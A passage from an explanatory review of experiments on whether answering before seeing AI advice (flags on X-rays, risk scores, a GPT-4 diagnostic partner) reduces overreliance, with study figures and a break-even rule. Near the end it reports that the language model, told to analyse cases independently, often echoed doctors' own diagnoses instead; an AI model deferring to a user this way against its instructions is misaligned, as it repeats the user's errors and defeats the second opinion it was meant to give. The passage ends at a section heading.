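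Rader and colleagues found that people did better when they answered first, but Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel found that they did better when they couldn't form an opinion at all. The number of advisors may explain the difference. With five or six advisors, the errors in their estimates partly cancel out, and a person's own opinion mostly interferes with averaging them. With one advisor, the person's own estimate is half of the evidence. An AI program is usually a single advisor, so Rader and colleagues' age-guessing studies are probably the better guide to AI advice.

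They differ from a typical AI experiment in two other ways. First, the group with early advice read it before seeing the photograph, whereas in a concurrent design the X-ray and the flag appear together. Second, ages lie on a scale, so advice can be nearly the same as the first guess. When a radiologist and the program disagree on a yes/no question, she can't see how far apart they are, so comparing the answers gives her less help in deciding who is right.

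### Two artefacts of the procedure

Participants who are asked the same question twice may take the repetition as a hint that the researcher expects a different answer. Researchers call this a demand effect. It would make participants switch to the advice more often, whether the advice is right or wrong, while commitment to their first answer would make them switch less. The two effects could cancel out, so an experiment that finds no overall change in switching doesn't show that the first answer had no effect.

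The other artefact arises because participants who know that help is coming, and that only the final answer counts, have little reason to work hard on their first answer. Suppose a radiologist would get 75 of 100 X-rays right working alone, but only 70 when she knows that she will see the program's answer afterwards. If she ends up with 78 right, the program seems to have added 8 right answers when it really added 3. The switch fraction also overstates the advice's influence, because she readily gives up careless first answers that conflict with the program's. A researcher can detect the problem by comparing the first answers with those of a no-AI group.

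### What survey researchers found

Political scientists have tested on a much larger scale whether asking for an opinion beforehand distorts an experiment. In a typical survey experiment, respondents read either some information or a control text, and then state an opinion. Researchers can get a more precise result by also asking for the opinion before the text, but many have avoided this because they feared respondents would stick to their earlier answers to seem consistent.

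*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) used six studies to compare asking respondents only after a treatment with also asking them beforehand. Asking beforehand tended to give the same results with much greater precision. To detect an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, a study needs about 1,000 respondents if it asks only afterwards, and 200 to 600 if it also asks beforehand.

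In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) repeated the test with six published experiments and 13,163 American adults. They did find a distortion, with effects consistently a little smaller when respondents had stated their opinion beforehand. A later version of the paper, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, confirms this. Both versions still recommend asking beforehand in many applications, because the gain in precision usually outweighs such a small bias. Since the larger study was better able to detect a small difference, the two studies together suggest that asking beforehand most likely weakens an effect slightly, as commitment to a first answer would.

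This offers only limited reassurance to researchers who study AI advice. In one of the survey experiments, respondents learned that foreign aid is about 1 percent of the federal budget, which doesn't tell them how much aid to support. But a program's label answers the same question the radiologist has just answered, and may directly contradict her. The closest equivalent in the surveys is an experiment in which respondents learned that Democrats tend to favour importing prescription drugs from Canada and Republicans tend to oppose it.

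The two questions are also further apart in many surveys than in experiments with AI advice. Clifford and colleagues put them at opposite ends of the questionnaire, whereas AI advice usually follows the first answer within seconds. The gap may matter less than it seems, because Jordan and colleagues varied it and judged the design suitable even when the questions had to be close together.

A more important difference is the work involved. Respondents can report an attitude to foreign aid in a few seconds, but a radiologist has to study an X-ray before she can answer. A first answer might improve decisions in two ways, through closer study and through comparison, but neither can have much effect in a survey. The survey results are therefore mainly evidence about whether people try to be consistent.

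Survey researchers also usually have a safeguard that many AI experiments lack, a comparison group that doesn't read the information. In the repeated design, both groups state an opinion beforehand, so if the early question changes their later answers equally, the change cancels out in the comparison. An AI experiment that only subtracts each person's first accuracy from their final accuracy has no second group, so its estimate of the advice's effect includes everything else the procedure does to the final answer.

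### Checks a researcher can build in

The simplest check is to include a group that answers every case twice without seeing advice. All groups need identically worded prompts. In Yan's experiment, the no-AI group received a neutral prompt to reread the case and keep or revise the judgment. The trainees who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation got no such prompt between the recommendation and their final answer. Comparing these two groups therefore mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of the prompt, as Yan acknowledges.

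Researchers can pay participants for both answers to discourage them from putting little effort into the first. If each right answer earns a separate payment, someone who is unsure may give one answer first and the other later to be certain of earning something. Researchers can prevent this by paying for only one of the two answers, chosen at random afterwards, so that participants do best by giving the answer they think is most likely each time. Payment may also make people study the case harder than they would at work, which adds to another distortion in the experiment.

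Researchers can also protect the first answer by not announcing the AI beforehand. This works only until the first piece of advice appears, because participants then expect more. To avoid this, researchers can collect first answers to all the cases before showing any advice. Participants then return to each case after a longer gap and may have forgotten their reasons, so this procedure probably also weakens commitment and comparison.

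None of these checks shows how people would have treated the advice if they had not answered first. To find out, the researcher has to leave out the first answer for a random half of the participants or cases. The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed the underlying design in 1949 for experiments in which a test before the treatment might change the response to it. In his design, two groups take the early test and two don't, and one group in each pair receives the treatment.

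Suppose four groups of radiologists read the same 100 X-rays. The program is right on 80 of them and wrong on 20. The table gives the average number of right final answers in each group:

| Group | On the 80 images the program gets right | On the 20 images the program gets wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, then advice | 69 | 9 | 78 |
| First answer, then a second look without advice | 60 | 12 | 72 |
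| Advice from the start | 73 | 5 | 78 |
| No first answer and no advice | 58 | 12 | 70 |

The radiologists who answered before seeing the program's advice got 4 fewer images right when the program was right, and 4 more when it was wrong, than those who saw the advice from the start. These differences cancel out in overall accuracy, and both groups with advice got 78 images right. The radiologists who answered first resisted the program more in both situations, which is what commitment to their first answer or the pull of their own reasons would produce. In a hospital that shows the flag from the start, a researcher should expect radiologists to make more errors from following wrong advice than the answer-first group did, and fewer from rejecting right advice.

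The two groups without advice are needed to measure how giving a first answer changes the program's estimated benefit. Among radiologists who gave a first answer, advice raised the total from 72 to 78, a gain of 6. Among those who didn't, it raised the total from 70 to 78, a gain of 8. The measurement effect is 6 − 8 = −2, so the program's estimated benefit was 2 images smaller when radiologists had to answer first. The same calculation gives (69 − 60) − (73 − 58) = −6 for the images the program got right, and (9 − 12) − (5 − 12) = +4 for those it got wrong.

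Detecting these effects takes very different amounts of data. On the images the program gets wrong, the two groups with advice are right 45 and 25 percent of the time. If decisions are independent, a researcher has an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, at the 5 percent significance level, with about 85 such decisions in each group. To detect the overall effect of −2, the researcher would need nearly 15,000 decisions in each of the four groups. A study of ordinary size that finds no overall measurement effect is therefore very little evidence that none exists, and the researcher should plan to analyse right and wrong advice separately.

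Randomising cases instead of people needs fewer participants, because each radiologist provides both kinds of answer. It also gives her a reason to take the first answer seriously, if some cases never show advice and she can't tell in advance which ones. But her habits may carry over from one kind of case to the other. After a run of cases that ask for a first answer, she may start forming a private view before looking at the flag even when nobody asks for one, which would make the measurement effect look smaller than it is.

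## Experiments that vary the order with lay participants

Six studies have compared the two orders, or something close to them, with participants who don't make such decisions for a living. Their results differ, mostly because the researchers compared different answers and showed participants different advice.

### The early tests

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports two versions of an experiment. In one, 1,156 people estimated how likely criminal defendants were to be rearrested or miss their court date if released before trial. In the other, 732 people estimated how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. Each person judged 40 real cases. One group worked without AI, another saw an algorithm's estimate together with the case, and a third first gave their own estimate, then saw the algorithm's and estimated again. Three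 more groups saw the algorithm's estimate in other ways, such as with an explanation.

Each estimate earned a score of 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An estimate of 30 percent therefore scores 0.91 for a defendant who stays out of trouble and 0.51 for one who doesn't. The average scores were:

| | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
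| No AI | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Concurrent | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Independent-first: first answer | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Independent-first: final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The independent-first group's final answers were significantly better than the concurrent group's in both versions (p = .041 and .019), but the differences were tiny, at 0.03 and 0.05 standard deviations.

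More surprisingly, participants' first answers scored much better than the no-AI group's answers, although neither group had seen the algorithm's estimate for that case. Green and Chen think that people learned from the algorithm's estimates on earlier cases, and in the pretrial version first answers did improve over the 40 cases. After the first few cases, then, first answers are not truly unaided, which is a problem when they are used as a baseline. In the pretrial version, subtracting first-answer scores from final-answer scores gives an improvement of 0.010, while the comparison with the no-AI group gives 0.032.

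These results can't be split by whether the advice was right or wrong, because an estimate of 40 percent can't be either for a single defendant. The closest substitute is to check whether people gave the algorithm more weight on the cases where it scored better. The independent-first group did not do this in either version. Their accuracy rose slightly, but there is no sign that answering first helped them recognise good advice.

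Answering first may have reduced a racial bias. When the algorithm's estimate was higher than people's own, it influenced them more if the defendant was black. This gap in influence was 0.38 in the concurrent group and 0.07 in the independent-first group, but the baselines differ because Green and Chen used the no-AI group's average when they had no first answer. On a second measure, which requires only final answers, the concurrent group rated black defendants 2.3 percentage points riskier than white ones relative to the algorithm's estimates, compared with 0.6 points in the independent-first group.

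*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing with advice that was clearly right or wrong. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the pictures. Some designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The three forcing designs required participants to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

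When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion found the right ingredient 8 percent of the time. The three forcing designs raised this to 27 percent, still well below the 49 percent without any AI. They also reduced how often people chose the AI's wrong ingredient, from 64 to 48 percent.

Over all the pictures, people found the right ingredient 56 percent of the time with immediate advice and 57 percent with forcing. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the pictures, these averages imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time with immediate advice and 67 percent with forcing. Forcing apparently helped a lot when the advice was wrong and hurt a little when it was right, but right advice was three times as common, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

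All the forcing figures pool the three designs, only one of which asked participants to answer before seeing the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, but each participant tried only two of the nine designs, so each design had roughly 45 people and the experiment could easily have missed a sizeable difference. The experiment is good evidence that slowing people down reduces overreliance, but much weaker evidence about the effect of answering first.

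Forcing also helped some people more than others. People who enjoy demanding mental tasks chose the AI's wrong ingredient 77 percent of the time without forcing and 57 percent with it. Among the rest, the rate fell from 50 to 37 percent, which was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

### Which answers to compare

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) set out to test the order directly in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases. For each case, they read seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

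Half the participants gave their own judgment (high, medium or low) and then saw the AI's rating, which they could confirm or change. The other half took these steps in reverse. They confirmed or changed the AI's rating, and then gave their own judgment on a screen that no longer showed it. These are the shares who judged the third case correctly:

| | Own judgment first (74 people) | AI rating first (76 people) |
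|---|---|---|
| AI rating not on screen | 66.2% (had not seen it yet) | 36.8% (had already seen it) |
| AI rating on screen | 43.2% (second step) | 34.2% (first step) |

The difference in the top row is large and highly significant. Agudo and colleagues write in their abstract that wrong advice affects people especially when it comes before their own judgment. A reader could easily conclude that answering first protects people from wrong advice.

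The top row doesn't show that answering first protects people from wrong advice, because the people who scored 66.2 percent were judging the case on their own, before they received any. The 29-point gap measures the harm that wrong advice does, and it would be just as large if answering first gave no protection.

To test whether judging first protects people from a wrong rating, we have to compare what they decided after seeing it. The group that judged first fell from 66.2 to 43.2 percent after seeing the wrong rating, while the group that had the rating from the start scored 34.2 percent. The difference between 43.2 and 34.2 percent is the relevant comparison for an office where staff only confirm or change what the system proposes, and it is not significant (p = .256). The groups' last answers are closer still, at 43.2 and 36.8 percent.

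The experiment also doesn't rule out an effect of order. With about 75 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 9-point difference runs from about −7 to +25 points, so answering first could have given substantial protection or none.

Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first, and 15 of the 76 who saw the AI's wrong rating first, ended up agreeing with it. Nearly half of each group settled on "medium", which also counted as incorrect. A researcher who recorded only switches to the AI's answer would miss people who abandoned a correct judgment because of the advice but didn't adopt the AI's rating.

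In the two cases where the advice was right, 35.1 percent of participants who had not yet seen the rating judged both correctly, compared with 63.2 percent of those who had. This again compares judgments made before advice with judgments made after it. Agudo and colleagues don't report how accurate each group was when the right rating was on screen, so the experiment can't show whether answering first made people reject good advice.

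Their second experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants, who judged nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. Three of the cases had wrong ratings. The witness statements were less ambiguous, which made the cases easier, but the wrong ratings still influenced people. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, the average judgment rose from 18.1 before people saw the rating to 28.2 after. When the statements pointed to guilt and the AI suggested innocence, the average fell from 79.8 to 70.8.

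When the ratings shown were wrong, the order made almost no difference. In the group that judged first, 31.3 percent got all three of these cases right, against 29.5 percent in the other group (p = .765). In the group that judged first, 21.1 percent accepted at least one wrong rating, against 24.2 percent in the other (p = .545). The final answers can't be compared here because one group gave them on a three-point scale and the other on the scale from 0 to 100.

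Yan's experiment with trainee teachers avoids the problem by having both groups with AI advice answer twice. One group answered before and after seeing the recommendation, while the other saw it before answering either time. The analysis compares their final answers. Yan assigned 240 trainees to these two groups and a no-AI group, and kept 218 for the main analysis. Each trainee worked through 12 classroom scenarios. Those with AI advice received six correct recommendations and six that contained a plausible teaching mistake. An answer counted as right only if both the teaching plan and the reason for it matched an expert panel's choices.

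When the recommendations were misleading, answering first had a large protective effect on final answers. The independent-first group got 53.5 percent of final answers right, compared with 37.3 percent for the concurrent group. Its odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) were 1.91 times as high, with a 95 percent interval from 1.41 to 2.59. The trainees who answered first copied the misleading plan and reason in full 25.8 percent of the time, compared with 46.8 percent for the others.

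With correct recommendations, the groups scored 65.2 and 66.2 percent, and the odds ratio was 0.82, with an interval from 0.60 to 1.13. The interval includes 1, so the difference is not significant, but this does not establish that people can be protected against bad advice without lowering their scores when the advice is good.

But the interval also includes effects that would matter in practice. Applying its two ends to the concurrent group's 66.2 percent gives a range of about 54 to 69 percent for the independent-first group's true accuracy, so answering first might lower accuracy by as much as 12 points or raise it by as much as 3. The result for the trainees' choice of reasons is in the direction of a loss, with an odds ratio of 0.73 (p = .062). A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no difference, and these data are also compatible with a loss nearly as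 large as the 16-point gain on misleading advice.

To show that the two orders are practically equal when the advice is good, a researcher would first have to decide the largest loss that would not matter. If that limit were 3 points, the study would need between 3,000 and 4,000 independent decisions in each group for the whole interval to exclude losses of 3 points or more. Yan had about 450 and says the study was not designed to test for equivalence.

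Yan's figures also suggest that trainees often revised their answers against the advice. In the independent-first group, 10.3 percent of answers went from right to wrong after misleading advice, and 19.5 percent went from wrong to right after correct advice. If these had been the only changes, the first answers would have been right 63.8 percent of the time before misleading advice and 45.7 percent before correct advice. The two figures should have been close, because the trainees had not yet seen advice on the scenario and Yan had balanced the scenarios between the two conditions. The 18-point gap implies many changes against the advice, such as trainees correcting their own mistakes after reading a misleading recommendation.

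### Which advice people see

In Yan's experiment and those of Agudo and colleagues, all participants in the AI groups eventually saw the advice on every case. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) showed it selectively in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Their participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a real face recognition model that was right on 92.5 percent of the pairs. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice or showing it selectively can reduce overreliance, but that people then also reject or miss more correct advice.

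Their first experiment, with 80 people, partly supports this. Participants didn't have to give a first answer, but in one condition they saw the AI's answer only if they pressed a key, which they did on 26.5 percent of the pairs. In that condition, they were slightly less accurate than with concurrent advice when the AI was right (odds ratio 0.87, p = .049) and somewhat more accurate when it was wrong, though the latter difference was not significant. They followed the advice more often when they had asked for it, presumably because they asked when they were unsure.

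In a second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could request a score for how similar the two faces were. They requested it on 12.6 percent of the pairs, and agreed with the AI less often on those. They probably asked because they already doubted the AI's answer. When people choose which cases to get information on, their behaviour on those cases is weak evidence of what the same information would do if everyone saw it.

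Only the third experiment, with 86 people, asked for a first answer. Each participant judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with concurrent advice, and 40 in a condition where they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They could then change their mind. The shares of right final answers, calculated from the error rates that Kokje and colleagues report, were:

| | Concurrent | First answer, advice only on disagreement |
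|---|---|---|
| AI right | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| AI wrong | 71.7% | 62.4% |
| All pairs | 92.3% | 93.2% |

People who answered before seeing the AI's advice did significantly better when the AI was right and significantly worse when it was wrong, which is the opposite of the usual tradeoff. Overall performance did not differ significantly between the two conditions, and people did better in both than without AI.

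The conclusion that people reject more correct advice after answering first is based only on pairs where the advice appeared. When the AI correctly contradicted their first answer, people switched to its answer 59 percent of the time. In the concurrent condition, people agreed with correct advice 94 percent of the time. The two figures are not comparable, because the second includes easy pairs on which people would have agreed with the AI anyway. Kokje and colleagues acknowledge that once those pairs are included, agreement with the AI was higher in the condition with a first answer.

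Showing advice only on disagreement also makes the AI look worse than it is. People and the AI mostly agree on the easy pairs, so participants mostly see its advice on the difficult ones. The AI was right on 92.5 percent of all pairs, but on only about 64 percent of those where participants saw its answer, so some scepticism was reasonable. Participants were also fairly good at telling when to be sceptical, since they kept 84 percent of their correct first answers when the AI contradicted them.

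It is harder to say why they did worse overall when the AI was wrong. On 25.6 percent of these pairs, the first answer was the same mistake as the AI's, so no advice appeared and the mistake stood. Kokje and colleagues blame these cases, and report that the condition with a first answer does better than the concurrent one when these cases are excluded. But this removes the pairs that people found hardest from only one condition. Showing the advice would also hardly have helped anyone correct the mistake, because it would have confirmed it. The other errors, on another 12 percent of the pairs, came from people who switched from the right answer to the AI's wrong one. All these figures depend on only nine pairs of faces, so one or two unusual pairs could have a large effect.

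Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, let participants choose whether to consult the AI and also asked for a first answer. They gave 130 people two well-known puzzles. In the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents, though most people's first thought is 10. The Monty Hall problem is about whether to switch doors in a game show, and intuition usually misleads people here too. For each puzzle, participants with AI help could open up to three prepared questions to ChatGPT, and the answers were always correct.

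The no-AI group solved 33.0 percent of the puzzles, the concurrent group 48.8 percent and the independent-first group 66.7 percent. The difference between the last two was significant (p = .029), with an interval from about 2 to 34 points. Only 38.5 percent of the independent-first group's first answers were right, so most of the improvement came after ChatGPT became available. This group also opened twice as many questions (52 compared with 26), although it was slightly smaller.

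Answering first usually reduces reliance on advice or leaves it about the same, but in this experiment it seems to have increased reliance. This is probably because people had to choose to open the advice instead of seeing it automatically. Answering first could therefore affect how often they read the advice, as well as whether they accepted it. The 41 people in the concurrent group made 82 attempts at a puzzle and opened 26 questions, so they made most of their attempts (at least 56) without looking at ChatGPT's answer.

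The two effects can change reliance in opposite directions. Suppose radiologists must click to see a program's answer. When they don't give a first answer, they click on 40 of 100 X-rays and accept the program's answer on 80 percent of those, or 32. When they do, they click on 70 and accept the program's answer on only 60 percent of those, or 42, so they rely on the program more overall even though they are more resistant to the advice they read.

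Why people looked more often after answering is less clear. Trying a puzzle may have made them realise they were unsure. But the second screen also showed them the puzzle again with only ChatGPT added, which may have suggested that their answer was wrong and that they were supposed to click. Hussein Keke and colleagues also excluded 17 people whose account of whether they had used ChatGPT didn't match their clicks. Because these exclusions depended on what people did after being assigned to groups, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

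ChatGPT's answers in the experiment were always correct, so consulting it more could only help. If some answers had contained a convincing mistake, the same extra curiosity might have misled more people. The experiment shows that answering first can make people less likely to ignore good advice, but Hussein Keke and colleagues say they didn't examine overreliance.

### Where the results agree and why they differ

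The table compares final answers in the independent-first group with answers in the concurrent group. For Agudo and colleagues, the concurrent figure uses the responses people gave with the AI's rating on screen, before they judged the case again. The table omits Green and Chen's study because their algorithm gave probabilities.

| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | Right answers when the AI was right (concurrent / independent-first) | Right answers when the AI was wrong (concurrent / independent-first) |
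|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, three forcing designs pooled | 25% | about 72% / 67% | 8% / 27% |
| Agudo and colleagues, experiment 1 | 33% | not reported | 34.2% / 43.2% |
| Agudo and colleagues, experiment 2 (all three cases right) | 33% | not reported | 29.5% / 31.3% |
| Yan | 50% | 66.2% / 65.2% | 37.3% / 53.5% |
| Kokje and colleagues, advice only on disagreement | 7.5% | 94.0% / 95.7% | 71.7% / 62.4% |
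| Hussein Keke and colleagues, advice on request | 0% | 48.8% / 66.7% | no wrong advice |

When the AI was wrong, people who answered first did better by 2 to 16 points in every study where everyone being compared eventually saw the advice. The difference was significant only in Yan's experiment and in the pooled result of Buçinca and colleagues. Answering first never fully protected people from wrong advice, which still lowered their performance by 23 points in the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues.

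Yan's result may differ from those of Agudo and colleagues because the concurrent groups were shown the material differently. Yan's trainees read the scenario and the recommendation together. In the Agudo study, participants read all the witness statements on one screen and saw the AI's rating on the next, so even those who saw the rating before giving a judgment had time to form one. If people form an opinion without being asked, as Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel found with calorie estimates, the two groups in the Agudo study had nearly the same experience. The advice also differed. A rating of "high" gives people no reasoning to consider, while Yan's recommendations offered a well-written interpretation of the classroom, which may be harder to resist for someone who doesn't have one yet.

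The two studies that depart from the pattern also differ in design from the rest, because Kokje and colleagues hid the advice whenever it agreed with the first answer, and Hussein Keke and colleagues hid it until someone clicked. We can learn little from either result about software that displays its advice on every case. Together they show that a first answer can have opposite effects depending on when the advice appears, so a researcher who wants to predict behaviour at work needs to show the advice exactly when the real software would.

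There is less evidence about the effect of answering first when the AI's advice is right. The pooled result of Buçinca and colleagues suggests a loss of about 5 points, Yan's estimate is consistent with anything from a serious loss to a slight gain, and Agudo and colleagues don't report the comparison. Whether answering first is worthwhile overall depends on the size of that loss and on how often the AI is wrong, which ranged from never to half the time in these experiments. Only Yan both tested the plain independent-first design, in which everyone sees the advice, and reported final answers separately for right and wrong advice. That comparison involved 148 trainees at one Chinese university.

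## Experiments that vary the order with professionals

Most lay participants are new to the task, but a radiologist has read thousands of X-rays and may form an opinion within seconds, whether or not anyone asks for it. Asking her for a first answer might therefore change very little. Or it might change more than it would for a lay person, because a professional who has committed to a diagnosis has a reputation to defend. Only a few experiments have varied the order with professionals. Most are small, and their results conflict.

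### Flags on X-rays of dogs

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. An AI program gave a confidence score for every finding and marked those scoring at least 60 percent with a red triangle. The 11 radiologists in the concurrent group saw this output together with the X-ray. The 8 in the independent-first group gave all 33 answers, clicked a button to reveal the output, and could then revise their answers. A finding counted as truly present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had identified it.

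The concurrent group's final answers matched the program's on 91 percent of findings, and the independent-first group's on 89 percent. These figures are high mainly because only 7 percent of the findings were present and the software set every answer to "no" at the start. A radiologist who changed no answers would have been right 93 percent of the time, more often than either group (91 and 90 percent). The findings the program flagged are more informative. The concurrent group marked 71 percent of them as present, and the independent-first group marked 65 percent (p = .07, one-sided test).

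Even the 71 percent includes findings the radiologists would have spotted without a flag. To estimate the flag's effect, Fogliato and colleagues compared findings just above and just below the 60 percent threshold. A finding at 61 percent is hardly more likely to be present than one at 59, and the radiologists could read both figures, but only the one at 61 had a red triangle. If they marked findings just above the threshold much more often than those just below it, the triangle was probably the reason.

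Few findings lie that close to the threshold, so the researchers fitted a line relating the program's confidence to the chance that a radiologist marks a finding, and allowed the line to jump at 60 percent. A flag was associated with a rise in that chance of 24 percentage points in the concurrent group and 11 in the independent-first group. The raw figures show a similar pattern. The concurrent group marked 20 percent of the findings just below the threshold and 48 percent of those just above it, while the independent-first group marked 25 and 40 percent.

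The eight independent-first radiologists gave 10,560 first answers and revised only 70, or about 5 percent of those that conflicted with the program's. In 47 of these revisions, they added a finding that the program had flagged. The program flagged about 11 percent of findings, so these additions raised the share of flagged findings that the group reported only from about 61 to 65 percent. If the concurrent group would also have reported 61 percent unaided, seeing the flags from the start raised its share by about 10 points, compared with 4 for the group that answered first.

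The flags probably didn't cause the whole jump of 0.11 either. Unless the revisions clustered just above the threshold, much of that jump must already have existed in the first answers, before anyone had seen a flag. It could arise if the researchers fitted a straight line to a curved relationship. The same distortion should affect both groups, so the difference of 0.13 between them is better evidence than either jump alone. A researcher could check this by running the threshold analysis on the first answers.

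Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists revised so little because reopening a finished analysis takes effort, so people tend to disregard advice that arrives afterward. The independent-first group found the program useful on 17 percent of the images, compared with 36 percent in the concurrent group. They also seem to have been less doubtful when their findings differed from the program's. When they identified a finding that the program hadn't flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent in the concurrent group.

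The order mattered mostly for less serious findings. When the program flagged a finding that didn't need immediate care, the concurrent group accepted it 76 percent of the time and the independent-first group 65 percent. For critical findings, the figures were 67 and 65 percent. The researchers chose to make this comparison only after seeing their main results, so a new study needs to test it. If the pattern holds, early advice influences radiologists less when a mistake would be more dangerous, perhaps because they search for critical findings carefully anyway.

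Answering first didn't measurably slow the radiologists down. They spent about 190 seconds per image on average in both groups. But the standard errors were 22 and 36 seconds, so the data can't rule out that answering first adds more than a minute.

The small number of radiologists limits all these comparisons. The 19 radiologists gave about 25,000 answers, but each worked in only one order. The 95 percent interval for the 6-point difference in accepted flags runs from about −2 to +14. If one of the eight independent-first radiologists had accepted 90 percent of the flags instead of 65 percent, the group's average would have risen by 3 points, halving the difference. Fogliato and colleagues estimated beforehand that they had only about a 60 percent chance of detecting a 1-point difference in overall agreement. The difference between the jumps is clearer, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to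 0.21, though the usual formulas tend to make such intervals too narrow with so few people.

### The break-even rule

A simple rule shows how accurate an AI has to be before answering first does more harm than good. Suppose answering first gains *a* points of accuracy when the advice is wrong and loses *b* points when it is right, and the AI is right in a share *p* of cases. The overall change in accuracy is

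(1 − p) × a − p × b

which is positive only if

p < a ÷ (a + b)

Fogliato and colleagues give the figures needed for the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least, where the panel's verdict is most reliable. When the program was wrong, the independent-first group was right 66 percent of the time and the concurrent group 62 percent, so *a* is 4. When the program was right, the figures were 94 and 96 percent, so *b* is 2. The break-even point is 4/6, or about 67 percent. The program was right on 94 percent of all findings. At that rate, answering first would lower the radiologists' overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, because the 2-point loss would apply to nearly every finding.

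The break-even estimate of 67 percent is too uncertain to base a policy on. The standard error is about 4.5 points for *a* and 1.4 for *b*, so the data fit a gain of 10 and a loss of 1, which would put the break-even point at 91 percent, as well as a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, which would put it at 20 percent. Answering first could also reduce accuracy when the advice is wrong.

Break-even points are higher in the experiments with lay participants. Yan's trainee teachers gained 16.2 points on misleading advice and lost 1.0 on correct advice, which puts the break-even point at 94 percent. But Yan's data are also consistent with a loss of 12 points on correct advice, which would lower it to 57 percent. In the carbohydrate experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the pooled forcing designs gained 19 points and lost about 5, so they break even at about 79 percent, just above the simulated AI's 75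 percent accuracy.

The rule also shows what to expect if answering first simply makes people more stubborn. Suppose a radiologist is right on 70 percent of images, whether or not the program is right, and answering first makes her keep her own view in an extra 20 percent of disagreements. Her accuracy rises by 0.7 × 20 = 14 points when the program is wrong and falls by 0.3 × 20 = 6 points when it is right. She breaks even if the program's accuracy is 14/20, or 70 percent, the same as her own. Stubbornness therefore helps only people who are more accurate than the AI. To help anyone else, answering first has to make them better at telling good advice from bad.

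The rule gives every error equal weight. If accepting wrong advice does three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the gain should be multiplied by three, which raises the break-even point in the veterinary example from 67 to 86 percent. The rule also assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same whatever the AI's accuracy, but people may respond differently to a program that is wrong half the time than to one that is rarely wrong. The safest figures therefore come from an experiment in which the AI was about as accurate as the one the workplace would use.

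### Doctors and a language model

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) studied 70 American doctors, nearly all of them in internal medicine. Each doctor had one hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients, using a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. Of the 70, 27 could use the model from the start. The other 43 first wrote down their own diagnoses and next steps, using ordinary references such as PubMed, and then pasted the case and their answers into the model. Other doctors graded all the answers without knowing which group they came from.

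The doctors who used the model from the start scored 85 percent, and those who answered first scored 82 percent. The estimated difference was 3.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. Both groups beat the 75 percent that the 43 doctors had scored with their first answers. This baseline looks sound, even though the doctors knew help was coming, because doctors with only ordinary references had a median score of 74 percent on the same cases in an earlier trial.

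The order had a clearer effect on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on. The group with early access scored 8.9 points higher on these, with an interval from 1.1 to 16. However, this was one of several secondary outcomes, and the test treated the cases as independent although each doctor contributed about four. An interval that accounted for both would probably be wider and might include zero.

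Unlike the veterinary radiologists, the doctors who answered first often changed their minds. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of about 146 cases and fell in 12. The software may explain the contrast, because it showed the doctor's and the model's diagnoses side by side, with criticisms of each, and required the doctor to revise or keep the original answer. This comparison appeared automatically only for the doctors who had answered first. The others had to ask for it, so the two groups differed in more than the order.

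The two groups also received different advice. The researchers had told the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but it didn't reliably do so. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group. When the model had seen a doctor's answers, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases. When it analysed the same cases without seeing any answers, it included all three in only 3 percent. The sample covers just two of the six written cases, but the difference is very large.

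If the model repeats a doctor's mistake back to her, she loses the main benefit of a second opinion. The experiment also becomes harder to interpret, because the doctor and the model may agree only because her answer influenced the model's. Researchers can avoid this by generating the model's advice before the doctor answers and showing the same text in both groups. Everett and colleagues also don't separate cases by whether the advice was right, so their results can't be used to calculate a break-even point.

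### Scans, heart traces and explanations

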